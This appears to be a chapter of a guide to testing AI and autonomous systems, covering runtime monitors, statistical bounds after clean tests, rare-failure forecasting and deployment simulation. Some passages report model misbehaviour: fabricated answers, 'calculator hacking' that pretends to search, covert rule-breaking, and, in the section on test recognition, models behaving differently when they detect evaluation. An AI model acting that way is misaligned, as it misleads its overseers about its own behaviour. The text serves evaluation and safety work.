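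The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists further drawbacks, including extra complexity and computing time. It also warns that the boundary of safe operation is hard to define and to check in real time. Even a small delay matters, because a vehicle moving at 2 metres a second travels another 10 centimetres if the monitor delays its response by 50 milliseconds.

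Runtime assurance can also protect people and equipment during tests, which lets testers try riskier conditions. They should record each intervention as a failure of the learned model as well as a success of the backup. Otherwise, a vehicle whose backup intervenes every few minutes will appear to have a perfect safety record.

### False switches and human takeover

A false switch occurs when the monitor rejects a model that is working properly. Suppose the monitor checks the camera once a second and wrongly rejects the model in 0.1% of checks in clear air. That causes about 3.6 false switches an hour. If the vehicle crawls for 30 seconds each time, it spends 3% of its time crawling needlessly, and staff may be tempted to turn the monitor off.

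The team could require three alerts in a row before the system switches. This would prevent many false switches, but it would also delay each genuine one by two seconds, during which the vehicle travels 4 metres. Testers therefore need to report false switches per hour together with missed switches and the delay.

Switching back raises a similar problem. In patchy fog, a vehicle that returns to its camera at the first clear picture may change modes every few seconds. It could wait for ten seconds of clear pictures, but it would then recover more slowly. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues still listed recovery from an abnormal operating mode as an open challenge for machine-learning systems.

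Kaynar and colleagues used a second, stronger model to monitor an agent and send doubtful answers back for revision. In an early version, 39 of the monitor's 118 vetoes rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. They then replaced most of the monitor's final judgements with code that compared the answer with the tools' outputs, and let the agent resubmit after a veto. With the full monitor, which also advised the agent during the task, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

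When a person has to take over from the AI system, recovery time includes noticing the alert, understanding the situation and acting. SERC includes operator readiness among its testable requirements for resilience. Testers should measure takeover times without warning the operator, since someone who expects a test will probably respond faster. They should also take measurements both early and late in a shift.

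Tests should also include several handovers at once. If one supervisor watches ten vehicles, needs 20 seconds to deal with each alert, and fog stops four of them at once, the last one waits a minute before the supervisor starts on it. Similarly, if a database failure makes the refund agent refer 200 requests to staff who handle 40 an hour, the last customer waits five hours. The agent may have handed over every case correctly within seconds, so the shop should measure recovery by when customers get their refunds.

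## How far test results support claims about use

After 30 runs without a second payment, the shop's testers still couldn't rule out that the repaired payment tool failed in up to 10% of cases. A test without failures can't show that the failure rate is zero. Testers can calculate how high the rate could still be, but applying the result to real customers requires further assumptions about the system and its use. Figures for the running examples are again illustrative.

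### The bound after a clean test

If an agent fails each run with probability p, and no run affects another, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the largest p that would still give a clean test a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. For a large number of runs n, all without failure, the bound is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

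To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester solves for n instead:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,955.8

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs 29,956 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 47,400 runs in total to support the same claim. Good agents can also fail the zero-failure test. An agent that fails on average once in 100,000 runs, a tenth of the claimed limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 29,956 runs.

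The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests. If the shop tested many agents that each fail 1% of the time, about 5% of them would complete 300 runs without a failure. An agent that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, since that chance also depends on how many of the agents the shop tests are bad. Retesting also weakens the evidence, and readers can't see this if the team reports only the last test. If a team makes five attempts at a repair, none of which lowers the 1% failure rate, there is a 22% chance that at least one version passes a 300-run test.

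The bound also covers only the failures that the test oracle detects. If a judge detects 80% of wrong payments, 300 runs with no reported failure support a bound of about 1.2%.

Testing alone can't support claims about the rarest failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing a system against that target would take about 3 billion flight hours without such an error, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for more than 300 years. Claims about failures this rare have to rest partly on knowledge of the design, as when the shop's testers read the few lines of code that block a second payment.

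### Repeated tasks carry less information

The shop could get its 300 runs by writing 30 test requests and running each ten times. This is less work than writing 300 requests, but the ten runs of one request tend to have similar results. If the agent misreads a certain order format, it may fail most runs of the request that uses that format and no runs of the other requests.

The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how alike runs of the same task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if all ten always give the same result. Assume that ρ is 0.5 and that a single run's result has variance σ². Ten independent runs would give a total number of failures with variance 10σ². With correlation, each of the 90 ordered pairs of runs adds another ρσ²:

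10σ² + 90 × 0.5σ² = 55σ²

The variance is 5.5 times as large. Statisticians call this ratio the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for m runs per task. Dividing 300 by 5.5 gives about 55, so the 300 runs provide roughly as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%.

| Within-task correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound |
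|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% |

These bounds are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas a test with no failures is an extreme result. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound is about 5.0% if a few tasks fail roughly half the time and the rest never fail. It is about 3.4% under the standard beta-binomial model, in which failure rates vary continuously from task to task.

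The shop can't determine which row applies from a test with no failures. Testers estimate the correlation from whether failures cluster in the same tasks, so without any failures the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. An agent with a small, independent chance of failing each request and one that always fails a rare type of request can both produce 300 passes.

The shop therefore has to estimate the correlation from other evidence. If 10 of an earlier version's 12 failed runs came from one request, a high correlation is reasonable, although the repair may have changed the pattern. Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count tasks instead of runs. If the shop can get 300 new requests, running each one once avoids the need for this estimate. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how consistent the agent is.

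The camera team has the same problem when many of its pictures come from one video. Even 300 different requests may be dependent if they all run on the same slow server during the same afternoon.

### Exposure and overdispersion

Once a system is in use, analysts divide its failures by its exposure, such as miles driven or requests handled, and the choice of unit can change the result. If a new version of the refund agent makes three times as many tool calls per request, its errors per call could fall while its errors per request rise.

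For the self-driving cars in California, Pan and colleagues used miles as the exposure. They modelled each company's monthly number of exits from autonomous mode as

expected exits in month t = miles driven in month t × exp(α + βt)

Waymo's trend, given by the slope β, was −0.021, so its rate per mile fell by about 2% each month (e^−0.021 = 0.979). To judge whether that fall could be due to chance, the analyst needs to know how much monthly counts normally vary.

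The simplest assumption is that exits occur independently. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a month with 9 expected exits has a standard deviation of 3. Real counts often vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. For example, roadworks on a busy test route could cause a dozen exits in one month and none in the next.

Pan and colleagues measured overdispersion by taking (observed − expected)² / expected for each month, adding up the results and dividing by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. This figure, φ, is close to 1 if the Poisson assumption holds. It was 2.03 for Waymo, so the counts had about twice the assumed variance. The standard error therefore has to grow by the square root of φ:

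0.011 × √2.03 ≈ 0.016

Waymo's slope is 1.9 standard errors below zero with the original standard error, which is borderline evidence of improvement, but only 1.3 below with the corrected one. The last column of the table gives approximate 95% intervals based on the corrected figures.

| Company | Slope | φ | Corrected standard error | Monthly change in exits per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −5.1% to +1.0% |
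| Cruise | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI improved by this measure even after the correction. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor Waymo rather than claiming progress. Waymo may still have improved, since its interval also includes a fall of 5% a month, which would halve the rate in just over a year. Zoox had driven too few miles for its flat slope to mean much.

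The correction widens the margin of error but does not explain the extra variation. Pan and colleagues suggest that clustered months, changes in the fleet or a different mix of routes could be responsible. These factors could also produce a trend. If a company moves its cars to easier roads, exits per mile fall even though the software is no better.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test of 1,000 requests with no failures gives little information about the worst result in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from the AI developer Anthropic, tried to learn more from a small test by measuring how close each input comes to causing a failure.

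Their measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour. One run gives only a yes or no, but a tester can run the same message many times, or calculate the probability of a particular output directly from the model. The method then takes four steps:

1. Convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
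3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of inputs that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one input in n will exceed, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent might reveal another customer's address. In a test of 1,000 messages, the fitted line implies that one message in 100 scores above −2.2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.7. The score that one message is expected to exceed therefore rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in the number of messages.

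| Number of messages | Score that one message exceeds | Chance that this message reveals an address |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.7 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | 4% |
| 100,000 | −0.7 | 13% |

The agent might never reveal an address during the test, but the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 messages will cause it to reveal one about one time in eight. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all messages, which can be high even if no single message is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 messages had a 0.001% chance of revealing an address, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%.

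The tests used model-written requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. Many of the large errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

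Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. It also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test. Because the line is fitted to only ten scores, a different sample can give a different forecast.

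The method did worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts that a public dataset marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the result was too low by a factor of about 60. Forecasts can therefore be badly wrong even when the second set is only eight times as large as the first.

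Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways the forecast can go wrong. The line may bend because some score distributions thin out faster or more slowly than the method assumes, or the test may lack a rare kind of input that causes the worst failures. If one message in 5,000 comes from a customer who pastes in someone else's order, a test of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none, while 100,000 messages contain about 20. No forecasting method can predict the resulting failures if the agent's scores on ordinary messages carry no information about them.

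To fix this, they propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic prompts, this training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They caution that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, so testers should also check the model with measures not used in training.

Small samples can give misleading estimates of extreme values even when the fit looks good. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the tail index, which measures how slowly extreme values thin out. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou did not test the method of Jones and colleagues, but the result is a reason to repeat any forecast of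 rare failures on a fresh sample before relying on it.

This kind of forecast is most useful to the shop as a warning. If the line predicts problems at 100,000 messages, the team has a reason to investigate before release. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because the test is most likely to miss the rare inputs that could prove the forecast wrong.

### From components to the system

Suppose the camera team finds that its detector misses 5% of people in test pictures. The vehicle takes ten pictures a second, and a worker crossing its path appears in ten of them. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the worker in all ten pictures about once in 10 trillion crossings. But a worker the detector misses because he is kneeling in one picture is usually still kneeling in the next, so it could miss the worker in all ten pictures in close to 5% of crossings. The team would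 have to test whole crossings to find the actual rate.

Combining separate components raises the same difficulty. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless there is evidence that failures are independent. The size of the error depends on how the parts fit together:

- If a task needs three components to work and each fails 1% of the time, independence gives a 3.0% failure rate. The true rate lies between 1% and 3%, so the assumption does little harm.
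- If the system fails only when two detectors both miss someone, shared errors matter far more. As with the two refund agents that each err in 5% of cases, the true rate could be 20 times what independence gives.

Errors can also spread from one part of a system to another. In one study that Pan and colleagues describe, researchers injected errors into the object detection and position-finding modules of a simulated car. A model in which an error in one module could trigger errors in another fitted the results better than models that treated the modules as independent.

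Pan and colleagues also describe a failure in which every part seems to work. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it.

Dividing tests among specialists can leave some problems untested. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Department of Defense and two research organisations, describes a security team that checks a robot's software for known weaknesses and a safety board that checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without testing whether a doctored camera image could make it move dangerously.

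Component tests are still useful because they are cheap and show where a failure comes from. But supporting a claim about the warehouse vehicle requires testing the vehicle itself, with its real braking software, its usual load and the staff who work around it.

### When use differs from the test

Reweighting can correct a test with too much fog, but only if the tester knows what conditions to expect in use. Developers with access to real conversations can check how well a test predicts use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, had a new model write a replacement, and graded the result for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with how it behaved after release.

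When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, this method usually predicted whether it rose or fell. In the categories where it could be compared with a set of prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for those prompts. Overall, however, it forecast GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they would be the same as the previous model's.

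The largest error concerned a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, a factor of 21. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the service the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Realistic messages therefore aren't enough for accurate predictions if the tools around the model behave differently in the test.

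They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in one month may not hold the next. Their data exclude business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding tool, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

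Outside evaluators rarely have recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. If the true failure rate is 0.003%, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. The forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, but errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks.

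A claim based on test results applies only to the version tested, so each update needs its own evidence. If the shop ran 10,000 clean tests on release 2.3 and 300 on release 2.4, it can't claim 10,300 clean tests of release 2.4. The older tests are useful background, but the bound for the new release comes from its own 300 tests.

Users' behaviour also changes. Once customers learn that a certain phrase gets a refund, more of them will use it, and a random sample of last year's messages won't reflect the increase. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make continued confidence in a system depend on retesting it periodically and after specific events.

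### Models that recognise tests

All these inferences assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A language model may not, because tests are often recognisable. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise tests, and for any effect this has on its behaviour.

By 2025, evidence had accumulated that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of an alignment test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. That doesn't establish that the models use the distinction, since the classifier might respond to differences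 in style or format.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The test records often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. When the researchers rebuilt real conversations with a new final reply, GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests at a rate close to that for real conversations.

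A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while taking it. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. Written reasoning may leave out what influenced a model, so these figures could underestimate how often the model considered that it was being evaluated.

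There is also some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its results. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study, researchers working with OpenAI trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the other. After training, both models also mentioned more often that they were being evaluated, and the researchers think this probably explains part of the improvement. They don't say how much, so outsiders can't calculate how much better the models would behave in use.

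More runs don't help if the agent follows the refund policy strictly because it recognises a test. Even 29,956 clean runs would put a tight bound only on its behaviour in tests, not on its behaviour with customers. The shop can make the tests harder to recognise by using real message formats, plausible names and a full order history, and by removing giveaways such as a customer called "Test User". It can also run the same requests with and without those giveaways. A clear difference in the agent's behaviour would show that it responds to them. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because both versions may contain clues that the testers haven't noticed.

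This worry largely disappears for simpler systems. The warehouse detector would not respond differently to a picture just because it was part of a test, although the cleaner lighting of a test hall may still affect its results.

### What a report must state

"The agent is 99.9% reliable" gives a reader no way to judge the claim. Pan and colleagues require any claim to come with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. Their written reliability case also covers the system's intended function, the metrics and the limits of the evidence. Kapusta and colleagues similarly tie every claim to a defined scope. A tester should also include the details that determine the size of the bound and whether it applies to real use. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

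| Item | What the shop reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests lead to a second payment |
| System under test | Agent release 2.4, with its model version, standing instructions, tools and surrounding software |
| Scope | Customers writing in English about their own orders, with the payment tool timing out as often as it did in September |
| Failure definition and oracle | Any payment beyond what the shop owes, checked against the payment provider's ledger |
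| Sample | 3,000 requests drawn at random from September's messages, one from each customer, run once each |
| Result | No second payments; 95% upper bound of 0.10% |
| Dependence | No repeated requests, but all runs took place in the same week |
| Earlier attempts | Release 2.3 made three second payments in a test of the same size |
| Differences from use | Simulated replies from customers; copy of the payment tool |
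| Signs of test recognition | No mention of testing in 200 run records that a person read |
| Retest when | The model, instructions or tools change, or the shop starts selling in another country |
| Monitoring | Daily comparison of refunds with the ledger, reported per 10,000 requests |

A reader can use these entries to check the claim. For instance, after reading the line on dependence, they might check whether the payment tool was unusually stable that week. If it was, the 3,000 runs contained few of the timeouts that cause second payments, and the bound is too low for a normal week.

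To decide whether the bound is good enough, the shop also has to work out how many failures it allows in actual use. At 10,000 requests a week, a bound of 0.10% allows up to about ten duplicate payments. If each costs $40, the shop could lose $400 a week and might reasonably accept that. The same bound on disclosures of customers' addresses would allow up to about ten disclosures a week, and the shop would need either far more evidence or a search tool that can't return other people's orders.
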